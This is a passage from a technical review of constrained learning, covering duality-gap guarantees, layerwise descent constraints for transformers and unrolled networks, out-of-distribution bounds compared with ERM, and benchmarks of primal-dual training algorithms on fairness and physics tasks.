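A small duality gap means that the dual problem's optimal value is close to the constrained problem's, but it doesn't guarantee that a network found by minimising the Lagrangian satisfies the constraints. The theorem guarantees that at least one minimiser nearly satisfies them, but others may not. In the cosine problem at λ = 1, one minimiser satisfies the limit and the other breaks it. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues state the theorem for any stationary point, meaning any point where the gradient is zero. This is a stronger claim than Chamon and colleagues prove, because their result covers only global minimisers.

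*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) proves that every network that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers is close to the best function, and that its constraint values are close to that function's. The paper assumes that all losses are convex in the prediction and that the objective is strongly convex, so that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount μ in every direction. The best function is then unique, and any function whose Lagrangian is within e of the minimum is at most √(2e/μ) from the best function. To bound the difference between the network's optimal multipliers and those of the function problem, the paper also assumes that the losses are smooth and that no constraint duplicates a combination of the others near the solution.

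Under these conditions, richer networks make it easier both to fit the data and to recover a feasible solution. But the guarantee on constraint violation is weaker than the one on the value, because it scales with the square root of the approximation error. Reducing the violation tenfold therefore requires an approximation error a hundred times smaller. The result also doesn't apply directly to layerwise training, because descent constraints aren't convex and the final loss isn't strongly convex in the outputs of all layers, since it doesn't depend directly on the earlier ones.

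Even where the theorem applies, it describes the network at the optimal multipliers, and training may never settle there. In a fairness experiment by Elenter and colleagues, the constraints kept switching between satisfied and violated after accuracy had levelled off. At least one was violated in 85% of the iterations they show.

Chamon and colleagues prove that a network drawn at random from all the iterations is nearly optimal and nearly feasible on average. The network drawn may well be infeasible, though. In the earlier mixing example, choosing x = π/2 in 60% of draws and x = 0 in the rest satisfies the limit on average, but x = π/2 always violates it. Random drawing also requires storing every network from the run.

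### Equality constraints

Some requirements fix an exact value. A fairness rule, for example, may demand the same rate of positive predictions in every group. An equality can be written as two opposite inequalities, but no network can satisfy both strictly, so the earlier theorem, which assumes strict feasibility, does not apply. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) replaces strict feasibility with a stronger condition: it must be possible to move the constraint values slightly off their targets in every direction by changing the network. The multiplier of an equality can be negative, so the dual step no longer resets negative values to zero.

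In the notation used here, their bound is

|P − D| ≤ (1 + Δ₁)Cν + C × K × R(ν) + (1 + Δ₂)ζ

Δ₁ and Δ₂ are again sums of multipliers. K measures how fast the network's output changes with its parameters. R(ν) is the greatest distance that the parameters of a nearly feasible network might have to move to satisfy the constraints exactly. The middle term is new because the proof can tighten an inequality in advance to absorb the approximation error, but it cannot tighten an equality. K can be large for a deep network, so the middle term may dominate.

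The proof also relaxes the earlier condition that the hull be decomposable. The networks need only lie inside some larger decomposable class and come within ν of one optimal function in it. This condition is more plausible for real networks, including those with only inequality constraints.

Barthakur and Chamon's experiments show modest practical benefits. For predicting reoffending under an equal-rates rule, a two-sided tolerance of 0.0001 worked about as well as exact equality, while a tolerance of 0.01 gave noticeably different results. The main benefit of exact equality was not having to choose a tolerance. For a convection equation, replacing fixed weights with learned multipliers reduced the average error from 2.46% to 0.62%. On a harder version, the error fell from 56.0% to 30.7%, but this is weak evidence of an improvement because there were only five runs, with standard deviations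 of about 25 points.

They also required an image classifier to fit each of 100 classes perfectly on the training data. Its accuracy was 75.2%, slightly below the 76.1% of ERM, but the multipliers correlated at 0.89 with the classes' test errors. The multipliers could therefore help identify difficult classes even when every class has zero training error.

### What the theory leaves unproved

The analysis of the training algorithm assumes that, for any multipliers, the primal step comes within a fixed error of the Lagrangian's global minimum. It does not prove that gradient descent can do this for a deep network. Chamon and Ribeiro cite gradient descent's success in ordinary training as evidence, but this evidence is less direct for descent constraints because the ordinary training objective never rewards raising a layer's loss.

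The analysed algorithm also finishes each minimisation before it updates the multipliers, whereas Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues take one gradient step per batch. Chamon and Ribeiro acknowledge that their convergence guarantee does not hold when the two updates alternate, although they report good results in practice. These theorems also do not establish that the last network from such a run is feasible. For instance, Barthakur and Chamon's convergence theorem covers only the average value of the Lagrangian over the run.

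The expected losses in all these results are averages over the distributions that supplied the training samples. Chamon and colleagues point out that a constraint can be defined on a second, fixed distribution, such as perturbed images, and that the guarantee then covers that distribution too. Training then requires samples from that distribution. Descent constraints use no second distribution, so a network could satisfy all of them on clean film reviews and violate all of them on noisy ones without contradicting the theorem.

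## What the proofs say about shifted data

Descent constraints apply to averages over the training distribution, so a claim about shifted data needs a further argument. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues first prove that the loss converges as the number of layers grows, then that the layers still reduce the loss after a shift, up to an error. From these results, they show that the loss on shifted data also converges. Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023) had developed the argument in *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* for networks that solve optimisation problems. In those networks, each layer must reduce either the size of the objective's gradient or the distance to the known solution.

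The argument starts from a trained network that nearly satisfies its constraints, but a small duality gap does not guarantee that training finds one. According to *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026), feasibility must be proved separately when the losses are nonconvex, because the optimal multipliers may determine only an average of the constraint values of several networks.

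### Convergence over the layers

Let F* be the lowest expected loss that any function could reach, and let Z(l) = F(l) − F* be the excess loss after layer l. If layer l meets its descent constraint up to the sampling error ζ, then

Z(l) ≤ (1 − α) × Z(l − 1) + ζ

This step works because F* cannot be negative. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues take each constraint to hold with probability 1 − δ. For the remaining cases they assume that the layer's output is within ν of the best function's output, so the excess is at most Cν, where C is again the limit on how fast the loss changes with the output. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

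Z(l) ≤ (1 − δ)(1 − α) × Z(l − 1) + (1 − δ)ζ + δCν

As long as the excess is above a certain level η, each layer lowers it. That level is

η = (1/α) × [ζ + δCν/(1 − δ)]

The last part of the proof uses a supermartingale, a tool from the analysis of randomised algorithms. It is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is no higher than the current one. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues follow Z(l) until it first reaches η and set the sequence to zero from then on. The result is a nonnegative supermartingale, so by the Robbins–Siegmund convergence theorem its expected decreases have a finite sum. If Z(l) stayed above η by a fixed amount forever, that sum would be infinite. The lowest excess among the first l layers therefore falls to η or below as l grows without limit.

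With α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, η is 5ζ + 0.26Cν. The theorem covers the best layer so far, but a network in use returns the output of its last layer. The recursion would also support a claim about the last layer, because once Z(l) is below η it stays there.

### Descent after a shift

Write D for the training distribution, D′ for the shifted one, and F′(l) for the expected loss after layer l on shifted data. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues assume that moving from one distribution to the other changes the loss after any layer by at most C times a distance between the two. The distance can be asymmetric, so d(D, D′) and d(D′, D) may differ, and τ is their sum. They then split the constraint on shifted data into three parts:

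F′(l) − (1 − α)F′(l − 1) = [F′(l) − F(l)] + (1 − α)[F(l − 1) − F′(l − 1)] + [F(l) − (1 − α)F(l − 1)]

The shift assumption limits the first part to C × d(D′, D) and the second to C × d(D, D′). The third is the original constraint, which the network satisfies up to an error of ζ. Each layer therefore satisfies its descent constraint on shifted data up to an error of ζ + Cτ.

Running the convergence proof again with this larger error gives the out-of-distribution theorem. As the number of layers grows, the lowest excess loss on shifted data, measured against the best function for that data, falls to at most

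(1/α) × [ζ + Cτ + δCν/(1 − δ)]

The factor 1/α appears because errors accumulate across layers. Each layer can add an error of Cτ, and the next removes only a fraction α of the accumulated error, so the total levels off at Cτ/α. If Cτ is 0.02, the shift adds at most 0.1 to the bound at α = 0.2 and at most 0.4 at α = 0.05. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues conclude that higher reduction rates give tighter guarantees, and their experiments with different values of α are consistent with this.

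The assumption does not specify which distance to use, and C and τ are not estimated for any of the experiments. The theorem therefore does not predict a specific loss to compare with a measured one.

### A bound for a fixed number of layers

Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization*, prove a version for finite depth. Their method, constrained dual unrolling, trains two networks to solve constrained optimisation problems. A dual network produces a series of multipliers, and for each of them a primal network estimates the solution that minimises the Lagrangian. The constraints on the primal network apply to a residual V(k), which is the size of the Lagrangian's gradient after layer k. They assume that the residual never exceeds some maximum M. In the notation used here, the average residual after K layers satisfies

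average V(K) ≤ [(1 − δ)(1 − α)]^K × average V(0) + (1/α) × [ζ + δM/(1 − δ)]

The first term is a transient that shrinks with every layer, and the second is a floor that does not depend on depth. With a retained factor of 0.8, ten layers and a violation probability of 0.05, the transient is 0.76¹⁰, or about 6% of the starting residual, and the floor is 5ζ + 0.26M. Even with no sampling error, the bound allows a final residual of about a quarter of the maximum, and ten more layers would barely change it. Lowering the floor to 0.05M would require a violation probability of about 0.01.

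Part of the floor comes from a simplification at the end of the proof. Keeping the exact geometric sum gives 0.21M instead of 0.26M.

Because the primal network is trained on one set of multipliers and may receive others in use, Hadou and Ribeiro also analyze a shift from D to D′ in the distribution of multipliers. The shift replaces ζ with ζ + 2M × d(D, D′). At a retained factor of 0.8, this adds 10M × d(D, D′) to the floor. If the residual starts at M, the bound exceeds M once the distance reaches about 0.07, and is then weaker than the assumption that V(k) is at most M. They keep this distance small by regenerating the primal network's training multipliers from the current dual network throughout training.

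They assume the objective is strongly convex, so a small gradient means the network's output is close to the true minimiser. The distance is at most V(K)/m, where m measures the curvature. This bound lets them account for the primal network's error, including the part due to the shift, in the guarantee for the dual network. One of their experiments falls outside the theorem, which requires a retained factor below 1. For power allocation in wireless networks, they list a factor of 1.05 for the primal network, which lets the residual grow by 5% per layer.

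### Ordinary training has a similar bound

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues do not work out what their shift assumption implies for ERM, but the derivation is short. They state the assumption uniformly over the network's outputs, so it should cover any network and any function. Let h be a network trained by ERM whose expected loss on the training distribution is within e of F*. Let F′* be the lowest possible loss on the shifted distribution, and g the function that reaches it. Applying the assumption to h gives

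loss of h on D′ ≤ loss of h on D + C × d(D′, D) ≤ F* + e + C × d(D′, D)

Applying it to g gives

F* ≤ loss of g on D ≤ loss of g on D′ + C × d(D, D′) = F′* + C × d(D, D′)

Combining the two lines gives

loss of h on D′ − F′* ≤ e + Cτ

The shift costs an ERM network at most Cτ, without the factor 1/α. The bound also holds for the last layer of a network of any depth. If ERM finds the network with the lowest average loss on the training sample, e is at most Cν + 2ζ. The theory of constrained learning makes the same kind of assumption about minimising the Lagrangian, so the two bounds are roughly comparable:

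| Source of error | ERM | Out-of-distribution theorem at α = 0.2, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | Cτ | 5Cτ |
| Sampling | 2ζ | 5ζ |
| Approximation | Cν | 0.26Cν |

Only the approximation term is smaller for the constrained network, and it depends on a faulty step in the proof (discussed below).

The derivation uses nothing about how h was trained except its loss on the training distribution, so it applies equally to a constrained network with its own value of e. For both constrained and ERM networks, the shift raises the loss by at most Cτ, so a looser bound does not mean that constrained networks are less robust. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a constrained network to do better than an ERM network with the same training loss.

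If we read the assumption more narrowly, as a condition on the constrained network alone, then the proof simply assumes that this network is stable under shift, and it still provides no comparison with ERM.

### How many layers can meet the constraints

The convergence theorem lets the number of layers grow without limit, but a loss with a positive minimum cannot keep shrinking by a fixed share forever. The paper does not mention this conflict. Suppose the lowest attainable loss is 1, the reference loss f0 is 12, and each layer may retain at most 95% of the previous layer's loss. After 48 layers, the loss can be at most 12 × 0.95⁴⁸, or 1.02. After 49 layers, it can be at most 0.97, which no network can achieve because it is below the minimum.

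| Reduction rate α | Most layers that can meet the constraints | Factor 1/α in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 |

A higher reduction rate tightens the bound but lowers the maximum depth at which the constraints can be satisfied. This is a problem because the bound applies only in the limit of infinite depth. The duality theorem also requires strict feasibility, which lowers the maximum depth further. If each layer must satisfy its constraint with a margin of 0.01, the maximum at α = 0.05 drops from 48 layers to 45.

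Approximate constraints avoid the contradiction but weaken the guarantee. Infinitely many layers can meet their constraints up to an error ζ only if ζ is at least αF*, which is 0.05 in the example. The term ζ/α in the bound is then at least F*, so at infinite depth the theorem can never guarantee a loss below 2F*, even without any shift. Resilient relaxation has the same effect, because the slack takes the place of ζ.

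Holding ζ fixed while the depth grows is also questionable, since every new layer makes the network more complex.

The problem does not arise for Hadou and Ribeiro, because the gradient they constrain is zero at the solution. Text classification is different because some reviews are ambiguous and added noise destroys information. The constraints on RoBERTa limit the final loss to about 0.5% of f0. If noise in the training inputs makes that loss unattainable, the constraints are already infeasible at the depth used. Constraining the excess loss F(l) − F* would avoid this problem, but F* is unknown.

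### When a layer misses its constraint

In the recursion for Z(l), the term δCν covers the layers that violate their constraints. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues justify it by assuming that, for any function, some parameters bring the network's output within ν of that function's output. In the proof, however, they apply this bound to the trained parameters. The assumption does not guarantee that those parameters satisfy the bound, and there is even less reason to expect it at a layer that has violated its constraint.

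If the trained network came within ν of the best function after every layer, its excess loss would be at most Cν everywhere, and the descent constraints and convergence theorem would be unnecessary.

Hadou and Ribeiro's version of the proof avoids this problem. When a layer violates its constraint, they use only the assumption that the residual is at most M, so their floor contains δM/(1 − δ) instead of δCν/(1 − δ). The same change works for the transformer theorem, because the duality theorem already requires a bounded loss. If the loss is at most B, the violation term in η becomes 0.26B at α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05.

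This makes the result much weaker. With the earlier cap of 6.9 on the cross-entropy loss, the violation term alone is about 1.8, whereas guessing between two labels with equal probability gives a loss of 0.69. The repaired theorem would therefore give no useful guarantee for a film-review classifier unless δ were much smaller.

### What the probability refers to

In the duality theorem, as in the definition of successful learning that Chamon and colleagues use, the probability 1 − δ is over the draw of the training sample. Once training has finished, the network is fixed, so its expected loss after each layer is a single number and each constraint either holds or does not.

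The supermartingale proof treats a constraint violation as a random event that occurs with probability δ at each layer during the forward pass. But Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues describe Z(l) as a random variable with a degenerate distribution, meaning it always takes the same value. If a layer in a trained network violates its constraint, it does so every time the network is used, so averaging Z(l) over "constraint satisfied" and "constraint violated" has no meaning for that network.

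Hadou and Ribeiro say their conditional distribution is over the noise they add to each layer's output. But this noise is present only during training and does not determine whether a constraint on the expected residual holds. Hadou and colleagues also say their analysis remains valid without noise. The only randomness left after training is then in the input and the starting point, and the expectations already average over both.

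There are two ways to repair the argument, and neither appears in these papers. One is to average over training samples. For a loss of at most B, the average excess after K layers is then at most

(1 − α)^K × (average starting excess) + (1/α) × [(1 − δ)ζ + δB]

With the earlier numbers, the transient is 11% of the starting excess and the violation term is 0.25B. The bound applies to the average over many training runs, so it gives no guarantee for any single network.

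The other repair is simpler. If all L constraints hold together with probability 1 − δ, as in the definition of Chamon and colleagues, then with that probability

Z(L) ≤ (1 − α)^L × Z(0) + ζ/α

This argument needs no supermartingale and has no violation term, and covering all the layers at once barely raises ζ. Its remaining weakness is that it starts by assuming training returns a network that satisfies the constraints, which may not happen. Adding Cτ to ζ extends the result to shifted data and doesn't change the comparison with ERM.

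### What a proof of advantage would need

A useful proof would have to show that descent constraints reduce a network's sensitivity to its inputs. The shift assumption has no separate term for this sensitivity. Its constant C is supposed to measure how fast the loss changes with the network's output. But if the distance measures how far the inputs have moved, the change in loss also depends on how much the network amplifies changes in its input. If it amplifies these changes by at most a factor S, the constant should be C × S. S could be very different for constrained and ERM networks, but the theorem uses the same C for every network.

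Descent on the training data does not guarantee a small S. Suppose the earlier five-layer network, which moves a number from 0 to 3 by adding fixed amounts, adds 1.5, 0.75, 0.375, 0.1875 and 0.1875. The distance to 3 after each layer is 1.5, 0.75, 0.375, 0.1875 and 0, so every layer at least halves it and the network satisfies descent constraints with α = 0.5. But any change to the starting number reaches the output in full, so S is 1. The network in which each layer halves the remaining distance satisfies the same constraints, and its S is 1/32.

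Variation in the training data can distinguish the adding network from the halving network. If the start is −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the adding network's average distance is 0.75 after the second layer and 0.5 after the third, above the limit of 0.375. The halving network still satisfies every constraint. This may partly explain why Hadou and colleagues find that adding noise to the layers during training helps generalisation when combined with descent constraints. But ERM on the same data would also rule out the adding network, whose average final error is 0.5, compared with 0.09 for the halving network. A proof would have to show that the constraints reduce S by more than the noise alone does.

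A proof of stability for Hadou and colleagues' networks does not automatically carry over to the transformers of Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues, because the layers in the two networks receive different inputs. In Hadou and colleagues' networks, every layer receives both the optimisation problem and the current estimate, so later layers can correct the estimate if something disturbs it. In the transformers, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so noise in the input can destroy information that no later layer can recover.

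Even if constrained networks had a smaller S, that would only lower the upper bound on their loss. ERM networks often do better than their bounds, and ERM sometimes finds a network with low sensitivity without constraints. Proving that constrained networks do better would require a class of shifts on which the ERM network's loss is provably higher than the constrained network's upper bound. None of these papers proves such a lower bound on the ERM network's loss.

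For some networks, a check at inference can replace the guarantee from training. Hadou and colleagues describe earlier work on safeguarding, which tests each layer's estimate against a descent criterion and, if the estimate fails, replaces it with a step of the classical algorithm. The test uses the actual input, so it also works on shifted data. It requires an objective that the program can compute from the input alone, as in sparse coding. This rules out text classification and video denoising, where computing the loss requires the correct label or the clean frame.

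## Tests of primal-dual training algorithms

The guarantees so far assume a trained network that at least nearly satisfies its constraints. Training does not always produce one, as in the video runs that never became feasible. Most tests of the training algorithms use constraints other than layerwise descent, such as equal treatment of demographic groups, limits on network size or physical laws, but the alternating steps are much the same.

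### Overshoot, runaway multipliers and noise

In the one-parameter example with the limit θ ≤ 1, the multiplier overshot because it had added up all the earlier violations. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, show the same effect in an image classifier in which each layer could keep at most 30% of its weights. With the plain dual step, the layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit. The network was feasible but had less capacity than the limit allowed, and its test accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 86.2% for a damped method. If the multipliers keep oscillating, the network may be infeasible when training stops.

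When no network can satisfy a constraint, the plain dual step increases the multiplier forever. A constant violation of 0.1 with a dual step size of 0.1 adds 0.01 per batch, so after 10,000 batches the multiplier is 100 and the original loss has little influence on training. Ramirez and colleagues find this growth useful because it often reveals an impossible constraint. Resilient relaxation stops the growth by loosening the constraint.

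Noise is a separate problem, because training estimates each constraint from a small batch. The estimate of a descent constraint is correct on average, since F(l) − (1 − α)F(l − 1) is a linear combination of two average losses. Squaring the estimate, taking its absolute value or picking the largest of several estimates introduces bias. Suppose a classifier has the same loss on each of 100 classes, and the estimate of each class's loss from four images in a batch has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest gap between two classes in the batch is about 2.5 on average, although the true gap is zero.

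Resetting negative multipliers to zero adds a smaller bias, which does affect descent constraints. A constraint satisfied with slack should have a multiplier of zero, but noise can only push the multiplier up from zero. With a dual step size of 0.1, a slack of 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the multiplier averages about 0.2. Halving the dual step size roughly halves this average.

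### Damping the multipliers

The simplest remedy is to use a smaller step size for the multipliers than for the network. Zhang, Paternain and Ribeiro (2021), in *Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning*, used 0.0001 for the multipliers and 0.001 for the network when they trained a small network to predict how an object moves under friction. They added a constraint requiring extra accuracy near the object's target, which lowered the average error there from 0.083 to 0.048 but raised the error over all states from 0.110 to 0.136. They warn that the method may stop at a local optimum or a saddle point. The dual step size can also be too small. In the classification test where 15 of 20 dual step sizes met the target, the five smallest missed it because the multiplier grew too slowly.

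The augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the squared violation, with a weight of c/2. In the one-parameter example, the slope in the primal step becomes

2(θ − 3) + max(0, λ + c(θ − 1))

and the dual step stays the same. The current violation now pushes θ down immediately, before the multiplier has had time to grow. As θ approaches the limit, this extra push fades. With the same step sizes as before, the oscillation disappears at c = 1:

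| Round | θ, plain | λ, plain | θ, c = 1 | λ, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 2.000 | 2.500 | 1.500 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 4.375 | 1.625 | 3.125 |
| 5 | 0.992 | 4.711 | 1.219 | 3.719 |
| 8 | 0.812 | 4.118 | 1.039 | 3.953 |
| 12 | 1.013 | 3.933 | 1.003 | 3.996 |

Too much damping can prevent convergence, because the penalty that adds it also makes the curve steeper. Once c exceeds 5.5, the primal step size of 0.25 is too large for the steps to converge.

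The penalty also explains why damping solves the cosine problem. At the solution for a limit of 0.6, the Lagrangian's second derivative in x is −1.25, so gradient descent moves away from the solution. The penalty adds 0.64c, which makes the second derivative positive once c exceeds about 1.95. For a limit of 0.8, c has to exceed about 4.6. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, explain that every strict local solution has such a threshold if it meets some regularity conditions. Above the threshold, the alternating steps converge if they start close enough to the solution. For a real network, however, nobody knows the threshold in advance.

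Sohrabi and colleagues borrow their remedy from control engineering. A proportional-integral (PI) controller responds both to the current error and to the sum of all past errors. Their version, νPI, updates each multiplier as follows:

1. Measure the current violation e.
2. Update a moving average of the violations: ξ ← νξ + (1 − ν)e.
3. Set the multiplier to its starting value plus κₚξ plus κᵢ times the sum of all violations so far, or to zero if the result is negative.

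With κₚ = 0, this is the plain dual step. A positive κₚ makes the multiplier rise faster while the violation grows and more slowly while it shrinks. If the violation shrinks quickly enough, the multiplier starts to fall before the network satisfies the constraint. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that positive momentum, a standard way to speed up ordinary training, corresponds to a negative κₚ and so has the opposite effect on multipliers.

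Without the moving average (ν = 0), PI control and the augmented Lagrangian are closely related, because κₚ times the current violation has the same role as c(θ − 1) above. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that, for equality constraints, both methods produce exactly the same sequence of network parameters. For inequalities, they prove only that both converge to the same set of solutions. The result requires a single gradient step between multiplier updates, as in layerwise training, but it assumes twice-differentiable functions and exact constraint values rather than noisy batch estimates.

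In tests by Sohrabi and colleagues, damping helped more in some tasks than in others. On a small linear classification problem, only νPI reached the correct multipliers, but every method that didn't diverge classified all examples correctly. In the 30% test, no layer exceeded the limit by more than 0.1 points with νPI. A third test required a classifier to give ten demographic groups the same rate of positive predictions. Both νPI and the plain dual step reduced the largest deviation from 20% without constraints to about 1.7%. Neither got closer to zero, even though the program computed the constraints exactly on the whole training set before each multiplier update. The researchers suspect that the noisy primal steps were the cause. νPI reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, against 89% for the plain dual step, but only with heavy averaging. Without it, κₚ amplified the noise in the constraints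 and the multipliers became unstable.

### A benchmark on census data

In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026) compared algorithms on data from the American Community Survey, an annual US Census Bureau survey. The task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The first experiment used data on 17,917 people from Oklahoma and required the average losses for white and non-white people to differ by at most 0.005. The second used data from Virginia and required the loss for each of five marital-status groups to stay within 0.05 of the average over the groups.

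They tested four constrained algorithms:

- ALM takes gradient steps on the augmented Lagrangian.
- SSL-ALM also pulls the parameters towards a running average of their earlier values. It estimates the constraint and its slope from independent samples, so that their product is unbiased, and it resets the multipliers to zero if they grow too large.
- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find a direction, and combines the answers from batches of different sizes to remove bias.
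- Switching Subgradient has no multipliers. It takes a step on the loss when the constraint holds within a tolerance, and a step on the constraint otherwise.

Two baselines used stochastic gradient descent, one without any fairness term (ERM) and one with a penalty from Fairret, a fairness library. The benchmark measures three gaps between groups, and smaller values are better. Independence compares the rates of positive predictions. Separation compares the same rates among people with the same true label, and sufficiency compares the rates of true positive labels among people with the same prediction. The Oklahoma test results, averaged over ten runs, were:

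| Method | Error rate | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.9% | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.061 |
| Fairret penalty | 21.1% | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.056 |
| SSL-ALM | 22.3% | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.046 |
| ALM | 24.4% | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.221 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.057 |
| Switching Subgradient | 21.2% | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.066 |

Kliachkin and colleagues judge ALM and SSL-ALM to be the best compromise between fairness and accuracy. The test results support this for SSL-ALM, which improved on ERM in all three gaps with an error rate 1.4 points higher. For ALM, the sufficiency gap was more than three times that of ERM. This figure may be a misprint, because the paper describes the test results as similar to those on the training data, where ALM did better than ERM. Switching Subgradient met the constraint best but reduced the loss less than the other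 algorithms. Its validation loss was 0.567, compared with about 0.45 for the two augmented Lagrangian methods and 0.7 before training. Its error rate on the test data was still close to that of ERM. Its fairness measures were slightly worse than those of ERM, which is possible because the constraint limits the difference in loss, not the three gaps directly.

They conclude that there is no widely accepted standard method for constrained training of deep networks. No algorithm has a convergence guarantee for constraints that are noisy, nonconvex and non-smooth at once. Even SSL-ALM's convergence proof covers only linear constraints. The benchmark is also small, using networks with two hidden layers on a laptop.

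### The penalty-barrier method

The Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method (SPBM) multiplies each multiplier by a factor instead of adding the violation to it. Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Methods for Constrained Machine Learning*, adapted it from a method for convex problems without noise. If g is the violation (negative when there is slack) and p a scale, the usual factor is 1 + g/p. When the slack exceeds p/2, the factor becomes −p/(4g), which approaches zero but never reaches it. With p = 1, a violation of 0.2 multiplies λ by 1.2, and a slack of 2 multiplies it by 0.125. Each training step works as follows:

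1. Draw a batch with the same number of examples from every group.
2. Multiply each λ by γ + (1 − γ) × factor. A γ close to 1 smooths out the noise.
3. Adjust p between 0.1 and 1 if progress towards feasibility is slow. A smaller p makes the multipliers react more strongly.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss plus the weighted constraint terms, and add a pull towards a running average of earlier parameters.
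5. Take one step with Adam, a standard optimiser, and update the running average.

The multipliers start positive and stay positive, so they never need to be reset to zero. However, an impossible constraint is more dangerous here because its multiplier grows exponentially and the algorithm does not cap it. With γ = 0.9, p = 1 and a constant violation of 0.1, the multiplier doubles about every 70 batches.

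Bosák and colleagues ran eight experiments three times each and report that SPBM beat SSL-ALM in three experiments and matched it in the other five. The table gives the best test loss in five of the eight experiments, followed by the largest constraint value at that point. The unconstrained baseline is Adam, with a fixed-weight penalty added for the two equations.

| Task | Constraints | SPBM | SSL-ALM | Adam |
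|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, 18 groups | 306 | 0.47; 0.183 | 0.48; 0.134 | 0.41; 0.595 |
| CIFAR-10, images in 10 classes | 90 | 1.13; 0.782 | 1.13; 0.634 | 1.10; 1.027 |
| CIFAR-100, images in 100 classes | 9,900 | 3.23; 1.471 | 4.64; 0.176 | 2.90; 3.127 |
| Helmholtz equation | 1 | 0.04; 0.003 | 0.10; 0.013 | 0.25; 0.075 |
| Burgers equation | 2 | 0.315; 0.000 | 0.389; 0.020 | 0.365; 0.012 |

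The three wins are on CIFAR-100 and the two equations. On CIFAR-100, the constraints limit the difference in loss between every pair of classes. SSL-ALM kept these differences small by finding a trivial solution. Its loss of 4.64 is slightly worse than that of uniform guessing, which gives every class a loss of 4.61 and so leaves no gap between classes. SPBM did learn to classify images to some extent, but its loss differed by 1.47 between its best and worst classes. For both image tasks, Bosák and colleagues found no settings that met the constraints on validation data, even with a 10% tolerance, so they chose the settings with the lowest validation loss. Each CIFAR-100 batch had only four images per class, which makes the constraint estimates very noisy.

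For the Helmholtz equation, SPBM had the lowest boundary error, 0.003, but this was still about 30 times the limit of 0.0001. The losses also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for SPBM and 0.5 for SSL-ALM. The clearest improvement was on the Burgers equation, where the loss and constraint values were lower and varied little.

The comparison tests the augmented Lagrangian less than the name SSL-ALM suggests, because in four of the six classification tasks, tuning set the weight of the squared penalty to zero. That leaves a plain Lagrangian with a term that pulls the parameters towards their earlier values. SPBM's running time is moderate. With 9,900 constraints, it took 5.9 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 4.0 for SSL-ALM and 1.9 for Adam.

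### Constraints or hand-tuned penalties

The Virginia experiment is a fairly direct test of the claim by Ramirez and colleagues that constraints are easier to tune than penalties. Raising the penalty weight from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the largest validation violation from 0.030 to 0.001 and raised the loss from 0.475 to 0.512. SSL-ALM was much less sensitive to its settings. Its two step sizes each varied fivefold, yet all four combinations had an average violation that rounded to 0.000 and a loss between 0.530 and 0.542. But the best penalty weight gave a lower loss than any of them. Kliachkin and colleagues describe the penalty and constrained algorithms' final performance as comparable, although the penalised model eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on the test set.

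Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints improve accountability. A constraint sets a level that others can check, and loosening it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight also loosens the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues concede that constrained training also has settings that may need tuning for each new problem, mainly damping coefficients and to a lesser extent dual step sizes, and that this discourages adoption. They respond that a bad step size only affects how well the intended problem is solved, whereas a bad penalty weight changes the problem itself. This argument holds when the constraint level is set externally, as with a memory budget or a legal limit. The reduction rate α and the reference loss f0 are not set this way, so choosing them badly also means solving the wrong problem. The argument for constraints therefore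 gives little support to layerwise descent constraints.

### Performance under shift

None of these tests was designed to measure performance under distribution shift. Kliachkin and colleagues split the Oklahoma data at random and kept the same racial proportions in the training and test sets. Bosák and colleagues divided their datasets 60/20/20 into training, validation and test data. The census data would allow a test of distribution shift, because a model trained on data from Oklahoma could be tested on people from another state or a later year.

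The experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which a controller used the learned models, come closest to testing a distribution shift. The friction model's training data covered positions and speeds evenly, but the controller drove the object to its target and kept it there, so it needed predictions mostly for states near the target. The object's total distance from the target, relative to its starting distance, averaged 4.57 with the constrained model and 5.66 with the unconstrained one. In a second task, a robot paddle had to keep a ball bouncing. It failed in 0.8% of trials with the constrained model and 20.8% with the unconstrained one, but the constrained model also had a different objective, so the constraint may not explain the difference. In the friction task, the designers knew where the controller would need accuracy and placed the constraint there, which they could not have done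 for an unforeseen shift.

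## Experiments on networks trained to solve optimisation problems

Researchers first used descent constraints on networks that solve optimisation problems. Such a network receives a function to minimise, and each layer refines the previous layer's estimate of the minimum. A lower function value means a better estimate, so each layer's progress is easy to measure.

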